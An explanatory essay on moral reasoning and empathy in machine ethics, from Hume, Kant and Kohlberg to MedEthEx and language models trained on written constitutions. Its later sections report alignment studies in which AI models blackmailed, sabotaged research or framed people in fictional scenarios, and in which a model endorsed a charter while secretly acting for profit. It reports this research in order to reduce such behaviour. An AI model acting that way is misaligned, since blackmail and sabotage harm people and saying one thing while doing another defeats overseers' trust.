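# Moral reasoning and empathy in the development of machine ethics

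## What moral reasoning and moral feeling are, and why machine builders ask about both

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave ethically through their own decision-making. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the smaller of two branches of AI ethics; the larger asks how people should behave when they design and use such machines. The field's philosophical groundwork dates from a symposium in 2005. Its researchers agree that the work is worth doing but still disagree about nearly everything else, including where to start. Some builders start with explicit moral principles. Others start with responsiveness to what people feel, arguing that humans have this long before they can state a principle. A third group wants both from the start.

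Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether morality rests on reason or on sentiment, and psychologists have argued since the twentieth over how children acquire morality.

### A patient who refuses her medicine

*Robot Be Good*, a 2010 Scientific American article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot can accept her answer, remind her again later, or e-mail an overseer, typically a physician. The Andersons gave it three duties to balance: to see that the patient benefits from the drug, to prevent the harm that might follow from missing it, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom they assume to be a competent adult. The overseer enters in advance when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could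 do and how long that harm takes to arrive, and the greatest good the drug could do and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated over time. Its principle is to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Under this principle, the robot should accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin tablet but challenge her refusal of a drug if missing the dose will harm her by the afternoon.

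A principle of this kind applies equally to charming and rude patients. Doctors can debate its threshold before anyone is at risk, and the robot can cite it when someone asks for a reason.

But none of the overseer's figures describes the patient's state of mind. She may remember how sick the last tablet made her, or she may be thinking clearly and have had enough. Malbois and Hurst-Majno (2022), in *Empathy is not so perfect!*, retell a case from the physician Jodi Halpern that shows what is missing. Halpern's patient, a successful executive who was paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator, refused therapy. Halpern felt hopeless about going back to talk to him and blamed her own inexperience, until someone suggested that the hopelessness might be his. Once she had separated his feelings from her own, she found a way to approach him. This is a single anecdote from a doctor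 who favours emotional involvement, but it shows how the feeling she had nearly dismissed as inexperience was evidence about why he refused.

A robot that aimed only to reduce the patient's immediate distress would serve the patient badly. Reminders to take medicine annoy people, so the robot would soon stop giving them, and the patient would go without the medicine.

The Andersons took some account of distress. They imagined a more complete robot, EthEl, for which ignoring a distressed resident would violate the duty to prevent harm, so it interrupts its rounds to fetch a nurse. EthEl treats distress as one more item in its calculation, alongside dosage times. Critics of the approach doubt that this is enough.

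*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari, 2023) reports a small field study and four experiments, with 2,150 participants in total, using stories in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient by force. Participants accepted forced medication more readily from a human nurse than from a robot. A builder therefore cannot simply copy into a robot the behaviour people would tolerate from a good human carer.

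### Reasoning, and three things that go by the name of empathy

Declarative moral reasoning means judging what to do by inference from moral statements that can be written down, such as principles, duties and rights. In the medicine case, a carer might reason that carers should accept a competent patient's refusal unless serious harm will follow, that serious harm will follow from this refusal, and that the carer should therefore challenge it. Empathic moral feeling means being moved towards or away from an action by a response to another's state. In a machine, the phrase refers to an internal quantity that plays the same role in steering behaviour, without implying that the machine does or does not feel.

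The word "empathy" is newer than the debate over moral reasoning and feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, and earlier writers said "sympathy". Researchers have never agreed on what it covers. Malbois and Hurst-Majno cite a review of research on empathy in medical education in which 85% of the studies gave empathy a cognitive component, 37% gave it a component of feeling, and a fifth did not define it. Two studies of "empathy" may therefore measure different things, so it helps to distinguish three meanings.

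Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, without necessarily being moved by it. A nurse sees a patient wince at a tablet, remembers that yesterday's dose made the patient sick, and concludes that she dreads being sick again. Inference from general knowledge is enough for this. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the name is misleading, since people tend to associate empathy with knowing from the inside how someone feels. Cognitive empathy can also serve harmful aims. A relative who wants the inheritance could use the same insight to persuade the patient to stop taking her medicine.

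In affective empathy, one person comes to share another's feeling, so the nurse feels some of the dread herself. Philosophers usually add that she must know whose dread it is. Without that awareness, they call it emotional contagion, as when a patient in a waiting room grows nervous because everyone else is and assumes the feeling is her own. Halpern's hopelessness began as something close to contagion and became empathy when she recognised its source.

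Work on machines tends to distinguish cognitive from affective empathy more simply than philosophers do. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulate agents that must each regulate their own internal state. They call it cognitive empathy when an agent can observe its partner's internal state, and affective empathy when a direct link makes the partner's state change the agent's own. By the philosophers' stricter test, such a link would count as contagion unless the agent also represented whose need it was registering.

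Empathic concern is giving weight to another's welfare in one's own decisions, whether or not one shares the feeling. The nurse does not dread the tablet, yet she worries about the patient and stays late to sort the matter out. Psychologists treat this concern as an emotion in its own right (philosophers often call it sympathy), and Malbois and Hurst-Majno report the psychologist Daniel Batson's view that it arises when someone values a person and perceives that the person is in need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a detached recognition of another's suffering might be enough to produce it. This matters for machines, which can plausibly represent a need long before anyone can show that they share it.

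Affective empathy does not guarantee concern. Strong shared feeling can turn into what psychologists call personal distress, an unpleasant state focused on oneself. An overwhelmed nurse may get relief by leaving the room. A robot whose "distress" rose with the patient's could similarly lower it by turning its camera away from the patient.

### Hume and Smith against Kant

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. We use reason to find facts and the means to ends, while moral approval is a feeling. We feel it on behalf of strangers through sympathy, the process by which I see the signs of your pain and form an idea of it so lively that it becomes a pain of my own. Hume saw that sympathy is a poor measure of moral worth, because it is stronger for people who are near us or like us, while our moral judgements do not vary in the same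 way. A master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus in a history book, but he does not conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume's explanation is that people correct their sympathy by taking up a steady and general point of view. They set aside their own position and consider how a person's character affects those who deal with him. He admitted that their feelings often do not change to match, so that they sometimes correct only their language. A carer with a favourite resident would make this correction by judging both residents' refusals as an informed outsider would, even while still feeling warmer towards the favourite.

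Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), put more weight on imagination. He argued that we sympathise chiefly by picturing ourselves in the other person's situation, so we can feel for people what they do not feel for themselves, as with someone who has lost his reason and laughs at his own misery. In his account, we approve of a feeling when it agrees with what an impartial spectator, informed but without a stake, would feel in that position. Such a spectator would understand a patient's terror of a tablet that she mistakes for a different drug, but would not fully share it. So both defenders of moral feeling built in a corrective that looks a good deal like a rule of impartiality.

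Immanuel Kant denied that feeling could be the foundation of morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a man who helps others because he enjoys spreading happiness. Kant wrote that this conduct is amiable but has no true moral worth, since it depends on a temperament the man might not have had. If grief extinguished his sympathy and he still helped because he ought to, his action would have moral worth. For Kant, duty comes from reason through the categorical imperative, which in one formulation requires us to act only on maxims that we could will as universal laws. If every carer acted on the maxim "hide the tablet in her jam whenever that is good for her", no patient would trust the jam, and the trick would stop working. Another formulation forbids treating people merely as means. It condemns the trick more directly, because the trick bypasses the patient's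 own decision.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant made it an indirect duty to cultivate compassion and told his readers not to avoid sickrooms. In practice, a Kantian nurse and a Humean one might act in much the same way. They differ over what gives a moral judgement its authority and what happens when compassion is absent.

According to *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016), an engineer who wants an AI to make moral judgements must at least assume answers to two long-disputed questions. The first is whether a moral judgement is a belief, which can be true or false, or something closer to a desire or an emotion. The second is whether a moral judgement has to motivate. Internalists hold that a genuine moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. On their view, a robot that prints "this patient ought to get her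 medicine" and then does nothing has not made a moral judgement, and neither has a psychopath who can tell right from wrong but does not care. Externalists think the psychopath judges correctly but lacks the wish to act on it. Frank and Klincewicz advise engineers that beliefs without built-in motivation are easier to implement, but concede that ease of implementation cannot make up for a mistake about what morality is.

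### Kohlberg's stages and Gilligan's reply

Psychologists came to the same divide by asking how moral judgement develops. The most influential answer is a stage theory, in which moral judgement moves through qualitatively different levels in a fixed order. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, built on Jean Piaget's studies of children's thinking. He presented people with moral conflicts and questioned them about their answers, interviewing the same Chicago schoolboys again every three or four years as they grew up.

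Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her and charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only about half the price, and the druggist will neither sell it for less nor let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done so. He scored their reasons rather than their yes or no answers, and sorted the reasons into three levels with two stages each. The reasons below are examples, and people at most stages could argue for either answer.

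| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Obeying authority, avoiding punishment | He shouldn't, because he will go to prison |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | Serving one's interests, fair exchange | He should, because he needs his wife |
| Conventional | 3 | Living up to what close others expect | A good husband would do it |
| Conventional | 4 | Keeping the law and the social order | If everyone stole when desperate, no law would hold |
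| Post-conventional | 5 | Honouring a social contract and basic rights | Property law exists to serve people, and here it costs a life |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Following principles that anyone could accept from any position | Even the druggist, if he might have been the wife, would put life before property |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes movement from one stage to the next as somewhat like a change of theory in science. A person fits new cases into her existing reasoning until too many don't fit. The old structure then loosens, and she relies on ad hoc reasons until a more inclusive structure forms that keeps the useful parts of the old one. Kohlberg measured progress by formal standards he took from Kant, so his highest stages resembled Kant's ethics from the start. The research programme withdrew its claim for Stage 6 after reanalysis left too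 little reliable data to support it. The sequence of lower stages has held up in later studies with other instruments, although many people reason at two or three neighbouring stages at once, which critics take as evidence against unified stages.

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan argued that Kohlberg had mistaken one moral outlook for moral maturity. His original sample was all male, and his interviews asked people to settle a conflict between claims, which favours those who think of morality as a set of claims. Gilligan contrasted two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake treats Heinz's problem almost as a calculation in which life outweighs property. Amy rejects the choice as posed. She worries that if Heinz steals the drug he may go to prison and be unable to look after his wife when she falls ill again, and she thinks the couple and the druggist should talk until they find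 another way. Her answer scores lower on Kohlberg's scale because she never ranks life against property. Gilligan saw it as evidence of a different competence, a morality of care centred on paying attention to particular people and keeping relationships intact. Like Kohlberg, she described three levels of development, which in her account run from looking after oneself, through self-sacrifice for others, to caring for both oneself and others.

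In the case of the patient and her tablet, a Kohlbergian interviewer would ask whether autonomy or welfare should take priority, while Amy would ask whom the patient trusts and whether her daughter could visit after lunch.

Kohlberg's followers collected data for decades, whereas Gilligan's levels rested at first on almost no long-term research and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, have gained little since. Her theory is therefore the weaker account of how people develop. But her objection to the dilemma format does not depend on the levels, and it also applies to any test that grades a machine on which side of a dilemma it picks. Care in her sense is more like a skill than fellow feeling alone. It combines cognitive empathy with empathic concern, and a carer can exercise it even when she feels little.

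### How machine ethics sorts its machines

Most discussions of ethical machines borrow a classification from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) distinguishes four kinds of agent. Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, intended or not. For example, robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduce the need for slave boys to ride. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety, like the cockpit device that warns a pilot of the ground. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

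A sickroom could contain all four kinds of agent. A wristwatch alarm that gets the patient to take her tablets on time is an impact agent, and a dispenser that will not release a double dose is an implicit one. The Andersons' robot is an explicit agent within a tiny domain, and the nurse is a full agent. The Andersons do not want their machines to become full agents. In their contribution to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, they count it an advantage that their machines cannot bear moral responsibility, because blame then stays with the human designers.

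Moor's scheme is imprecise. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that he never defines an agent, which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is one. Moor also allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed its value for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

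Moor proposed judging explicit agents by comparing their decisions with those of good human judges and, above all, by asking them for justifications and assessing their answers. This standard is close to moral competence, which here means the reliable ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it, act on the judgement and give reasons. He also granted that a robot without empathy would overlook human needs, because much of our understanding of others draws on our own emotions. As a remedy, he suggested giving the robot a theory of human needs and a list of behavioural signs to watch for, which amounts to cognitive empathy without affective empathy.

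Machine ethics also differs in how the ethics gets into the machine. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sets out three approaches, which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen later developed in a book. Top-down approaches program moral principles in, bottom-up approaches have the machine learn moral behaviour from experience or examples, and hybrid approaches combine the two. An article in Yale Scientific explains Wallach's reasoning with a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication. While the robot can do and perceive little, its designers can foresee the refusal and program the response directly. As the robot gains autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations, they can no longer list the situations in advance, and it has to make moral judgements without direct instructions. The Andersons' robot already takes a hybrid approach, since the Andersons chose its three duties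 and a learning algorithm derived the principle that ranks them from cases people had already judged.

The distinction between top-down and bottom-up design is different from the distinction between reason and feeling. A network that learns verdicts from thousands of labelled cases is bottom-up but may contain nothing like empathy. A programmer can also work top-down to serve empathic concern, for example by writing a rule that the machine must give weight to visible distress.

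### Three positions and four questions

Some researchers, including the Andersons, start from explicit principles. They hold that a machine should act on moral statements that humans can read and dispute, and should treat other people's feelings as facts to weigh when applying them. Others start from empathy and hold that helping behaviour develops when an agent's own condition worsens as another's does. They can cite Yoshida and Man's simulations, in which agents helped one another only when their conditions were linked in this way. Still others want both from the outset, such as the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, who adapted developmental stages to machines. They hold that reasoning and empathy should mature together because each depends on the other.

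People who work on machine ethics disagree on four questions. Does a learner need empathy to acquire morality, or are instruction and inference enough? Does empathy without principles lead agents to make bad moral judgments, as the psychologist Paul Bloom has argued it does in humans? What do language models, which can produce both moral arguments and warm replies, show about how moral reasoning and empathy relate? And can a machine that feels nothing be morally competent?

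## The case for explicit principles

A carer who dislikes a patient can usually find a respectable reason for giving her less time, and may not notice that the dislike came first. People who start machine ethics from explicit principles want to make this kind of self-deception harder. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) see this problem in the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, whom they otherwise follow. Ross held that people have several duties, including keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. When duties conflict, he told people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues reply that someone could then do whatever she felt like and claim that her strongest duty required it.

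A written principle limits that freedom. Like the medicine robot's principle, it treats strangers and friends alike, and people can dispute it in advance. Unlike a list of approved actions, it also covers cases its writers did not foresee. In a program that works by logical inference, the principle given as the reason for a decision is the one that produced it, whereas a person who acts on a feeling may have to reconstruct a reason afterwards.

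An impartial principle can still be a bad one. The Andersons' early program Jeremy applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user enters everyone an action would affect, how pleasant or unpleasant each would find it (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. If a visit is very likely to please a patient somewhat (0.8 × 1) and has a small chance of upsetting her daughter badly (0.2 × −2), it scores 0.4. Jeremy counts everyone equally and calculates correctly. But the theory it applies could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and most ethicists reject a theory that allows this. So the team went back to Ross's several duties and looked for a procedure to settle conflicts among them.

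### How MedEthEx learned its rule

Their program MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses the same three duties as the medicine robot, which concern harm, benefit and autonomy.

MedEthEx gives each action three whole-number scores, one for each duty. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. The benefit score likewise ranges from +2 for a large improvement gained to −2 for a large improvement forgone. For autonomy, accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if she doubts it, while trying again to change it always scores −1. To be fully autonomous, a decision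 must be based on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The team then gave the program four cases with the right answers attached, drawing on the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of their own ethicist. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for harm, +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists' answer is to accept, because a competent adult has control over his own body. Subtracting the wrong action's scores from the right action's gives −4, −4 and +3. The table shows these differences for all four cases.

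| The patient refuses | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would ease a passing virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months, because he denies he has cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

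MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. The negative examples here were the same four cases with the two actions swapped. Roughly, the learner starts from one case and loosens its conditions as far as it can without letting in a negative example. It ended with four conditions, and one action is preferable to the other if it meets any of them:

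- Autonomy favours it by at least 3.
- Harm counts against it by at most 1, benefit by at most 3 and autonomy by at most 1.
- Harm favours it by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.
- Benefit favours it by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.

The last threshold shows how the cases shape the rule. Surgery had a benefit advantage of 4, so the learner could relax the requirement to 3. It could not relax it to 2, because the patient who believed the rumour stood to gain 2 in benefit, and the ethicists had said to leave him alone.

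The rule is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. The Andersons' medicine robot follows nearly the same rule, without the condition about autonomy.

Now suppose a patient refuses a heart drug because yesterday's dose made her sick and she dreads another. Missing the dose will probably do her severe harm, but taking it would not otherwise improve her life. Trying again to persuade her scores +2 for avoiding harm, 0 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. If the nurse thinks dread is distorting the patient's decision, accepting her refusal scores −2, 0 and +1. Trying again is then ahead by 4 on harm, level on benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy, which meets the third condition. Accepting meets none of the four, so MedEthEx advises the nurse to try again. But if the nurse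 thinks the patient has decided after weighing the sickness against the danger, accepting scores +2 for autonomy. That puts it ahead by 3 on autonomy, which meets the first condition, so MedEthEx advises the nurse to accept.

Everything turned on a single point, and the nurse had to supply it.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy), so a committee could have filled in the answers by hand, but the learner also provides a rule that people can read, dispute and check for contradictions. The learner settles the other fourteen cases by assuming that a combination falls under a condition until someone produces a counterexample, and then it revises the condition. The team compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person goes back and forth between principles and judgements about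 cases until they fit.

The Andersons later generalised the approach. The steps on their project page, Machine Ethics, are to collect cases on which people agree, identify the features and duties that matter in them, derive a principle that balances the duties, and build that principle into a system that can act on it and defend its actions. Anderson's *GENETH* presents a general analyser for ethical dilemmas. It argues that the system should learn rules instead of storing verdicts, because nobody could list every preference between possible actions, but those preferences depend on a much smaller set of features. Others have taken up the medical project, including Meier, Hein and colleagues. Their algorithm, described in *METHAD*, advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

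### Why observed values are not enough

MedEthEx can be no better than the judgements it learns from. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, think that this rules out people's judgements, even those of ethicists, as the source of a machine's ethics. They start from the old argument that facts about what people do or approve of never entail, by themselves, what anyone ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, accurately learned how some Twitter users talk and was soon repeating their racism. To get from such facts to a conclusion about what a machine ought to do, a designer could add the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, but that premise is itself a moral claim and needs a defence.

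Cleaner data would not solve the problem, because a designer needs a standard from outside the data to decide which data are biased. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people favour their own group without realising it, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. They use the second finding to criticise the Andersons.

The Andersons can answer part of this objection. An ethicist's verdict that the doctor should accept the refusal is already a moral claim, so MedEthEx derives a general "ought" from particular ones, not from an "is". The worry about bias remains, but it also applies to philosophers who defend general principles, since they too have intuitions about which principles sound right. Kim and colleagues establish that someone has to vouch for the moral premises, but not that the premises must be general,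 and they say they are not trying to prove their own.

Their alternative is a hybrid in which ethics supplies the tests and observation supplies the facts. They evaluate an "action plan", which pairs an action with the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. One test, the generalisation principle, asks whether the agent could rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons might act in the same way while those reasons still applied. For an agent *a* with reasons *C* and action *A*, it reads:

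◇ₐ P( ∀x ( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The arrow means that an agent regards the reasons as justifying the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". For example, a man might steal a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it. The formula is therefore false for his plan, so the plan is unethical.

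The same test ruled out hiding a patient's tablet in her jam, but here the factual part is separate so that someone can check it. Ethics requires the formula to be true, and whether it is true depends on how shopkeepers would react, which a machine could learn from data. Ambulance software that used the siren on every trip, emergency or not, would fail the test if drivers came to ignore sirens that sounded all the time. Whether drivers would do so is also a question of fact.

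Kim and colleagues add a test of utility and one of autonomy. An action passes the utility test if no other permissible action would do more good. Pulling out into traffic without waiting for a gap may pass where drivers expect it and make room, but fail where it would cause a crash. Local custom can therefore change whether an action passes without changing the principle.

The autonomy test forbids a plan that the agent must believe to be incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are compatible if both actions could happen together or if the reasons for them could not both apply. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no car is coming, and a bystander drags her back from a car she has not seen. The bystander has used force but has not violated her autonomy, because her plan did not include crossing in front of a car.

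The example is persuasive, but it also shows how much depends on describing the other person's plan correctly. A carer could say that a frightened patient refuses the tablet only "provided it is dangerous", observe that it is safe, and conclude that overruling the patient respects her autonomy. The carer's argument would satisfy the logic, but it would misdescribe what the patient wants.

### Language models trained on written principles

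Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethical decisions must consist of rules. Companies that build language models instead write principles in ordinary prose and train a neural network on them.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known origin of this practice. The model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the results become training data. Anthropic argued that human raters had until then determined a model's values implicitly, and that written values are easier to understand and adjust. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that Constitutional AI works from a fixed set of principles and samples one at a time. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, a model learns the text of safety policies and reasons about them before it answers.

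In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The older principles included choosing the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic still sees advantages in specific rules, such as making a model more predictable, and the new constitution keeps some absolute prohibitions. Otherwise, Anthropic compares its model, Claude, to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of a checklist. The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks the document contributes to transparency, partly because it discloses awkward matters, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users, but that the transparency could have been more meaningful (Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic has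 committed to reporting the ways in which Claude's behaviour departs from the text.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than only showing it the behaviour. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

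In the researchers' most efficient training set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers in line with the constitution without facing any temptation itself. Training on this set worked as well as the best training on temptations while using a small fraction of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

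The effects are large, but Anthropic measured them on its own models and scenarios. The comparison also does not cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning. To obtain the reasoned transcripts, the researchers instructed the assistant to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the model may have picked up those attitudes as well as the arguments.

For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, including why they avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the wrong action, and a third on neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained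 on good conduct did best and the copy trained on bad conduct did worst. When the copies were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, and on one benchmark of concern for human well-being the copy trained on bad conduct did better than the copy trained on good conduct. Adding reasons to stories is therefore not always enough. OpenAI did not test training on a written specification of how the model should behave, but lists it as an option to explore.

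In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on a written charter for an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Among the crews that qualify for a voyage, the charter favours the one with the fewest assignments that year. The models read many documents about all seven clauses of the charter, then saw worked examples covering only five. Every model learned those five. On the other two, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The written principle did carry over to new cases, but much less reliably than its defenders would hope. The gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, because part of the improvement had come from the demonstrations.

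Developers can also train a model to apply whatever principles it is given, instead of teaching it one particular set. Bell and colleagues trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against the principles supplied, and revise it if necessary. They used 125 principles in training, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way, and held others back for testing. On the unseen principles, they compared the trained models with models that had only received the principles as instructions. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The trained models also did better on medical and financial principles. They did not refuse more often under adversarial testing, but when they refused, they more often cited a principle, gave an explanation and offered an alternative. These comparisons show only which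 answer fits the principles better, so the preferred answer may still violate them.

Reading a principle can also mislead people about what training on it will do. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how fine-tuning a model to follow one of 66 values changes its behaviour on the others. The model's internal activity while it applied the values predicted these side effects significantly better than the written descriptions of the values did. Inspecting a constitution is therefore a weaker safeguard than inspecting the clauses of MedEthEx, because MedEthEx applies its clauses directly.

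### Judgement, attention and motive

Critics of explicit principles object that a rule cannot apply itself. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that if people needed a further rule to apply each rule, the series would never end, so at some point they have to use judgement. In MedEthEx, the scores depend on this judgement but don't show it. The nurse has to decide whether a patient's dread of being sick is an irrational fear or a sensible response to what happened yesterday, and working that out takes at least cognitive empathy.

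The Andersons' team reduces the judgement needed to apply principles but does not eliminate it. Their design for an ethical advisor includes an interface that asks the user questions and turns the replies into scores, and the advisor leaves the hard cases to the user. Kim and colleagues point out that even moral particularists, who deny that one set of rules fits every situation, accept that people use rules in moral reasoning. Anthropic goes further and trains the judgement itself, as do Bell and colleagues. All of them accept that principles are not enough on their own. A more modest claim still holds, that explicit principles help people find where they disagree. For example, two nurses who use MedEthEx and reach different answers about the heart drug can trace the difference to one score and argue about that.

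A rule also has no effect until the agent sees that it is relevant. This problem does not arise with MedEthEx, because a health worker notices the refusal and recognises a dilemma before opening the program. Kim and colleagues' tests apply to plans that someone has already written. A delivery robot might follow the plan "if the dose is due, bring it", which includes no instruction to stop if the patient is crying. Those who start from empathy think that distress solves this problem for people by catching their attention before they think of any rule.

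The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), accepts that the categorical imperative does not enable people to notice which features of a situation call for moral thought. On her account, they notice these features by using "rules of moral salience", which they acquire as they grow up. Programmers can supply some of these rules, as the Andersons did when they made a resident's distress relevant to their robot's duty to prevent harm, but only the ones they foresee.

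Language models need less help of this kind, since they have read about most of what people find morally important. They can still miss that a principle applies to them. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail by the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and did not cover situations where the model uses tools and acts on its own. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. More varied training helped, even when it only added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. This is a practical reply to the objection, but it relies on broad experience to teach the model when a principle applies, which the written principle could not do.

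The objection from motive is that an agent can know a principle, see that it applies and still not act on it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has compared rule-following robots without emotions to psychopaths. The objection matters little in practice for a robot that runs on rules like those of MedEthEx, because its designers can connect the verdict directly to the action and it has no rival desire to overcome. Kim and colleagues also separate reasons from motives, treating a reason as what an agent offers to justify a choice, not as its psychological cause. The robot's patients would get the right treatment, though an internalist would still deny that the robot makes moral judgements.

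Language models do show a gap between knowing and doing. One model in the blackmail tests wrote that using an employee's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then went ahead on the grounds that its goal mattered more. Baines and colleagues produced the same gap deliberately. They trained a model on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this second model discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the first did.

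The result is less specific to principles than it may seem. After a few contrary examples, a model trained to value profit also made fewer profitable choices, down from 92% to 46%. And once the 164 examples were included, maximising profit was the only one of the two policies that fitted everything the model saw, and the model learned that policy. The experiments used an artificial task, and most ran only once per condition. Still, they show that a developer cannot find out what a model will do by asking which principles it accepts.

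One response, described in *Self-CTRL* (2026), is to reward a model when the rules it states match its behaviour. The training used 756 examples from eight categories of request, and consistency also improved in two categories and on principles that the training did not include. The method can adjust the behaviour, the stated rules or both, so a model that states a demanding principle and breaks it could become consistent by stating an easier one. Its developers would then have an accurate description of its behaviour but would still need to improve it.

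## The case for building empathy first

People who start from empathy have an explanation for why the model endorsed its charter but chose profit. They argue that a principle specifies what an agent should do but does not make the agent care whether it gets done. In people, concern for others provides much of that motivation. A nurse who minds that her patient is in pain will help without consulting a rule, even in situations no rule covers.

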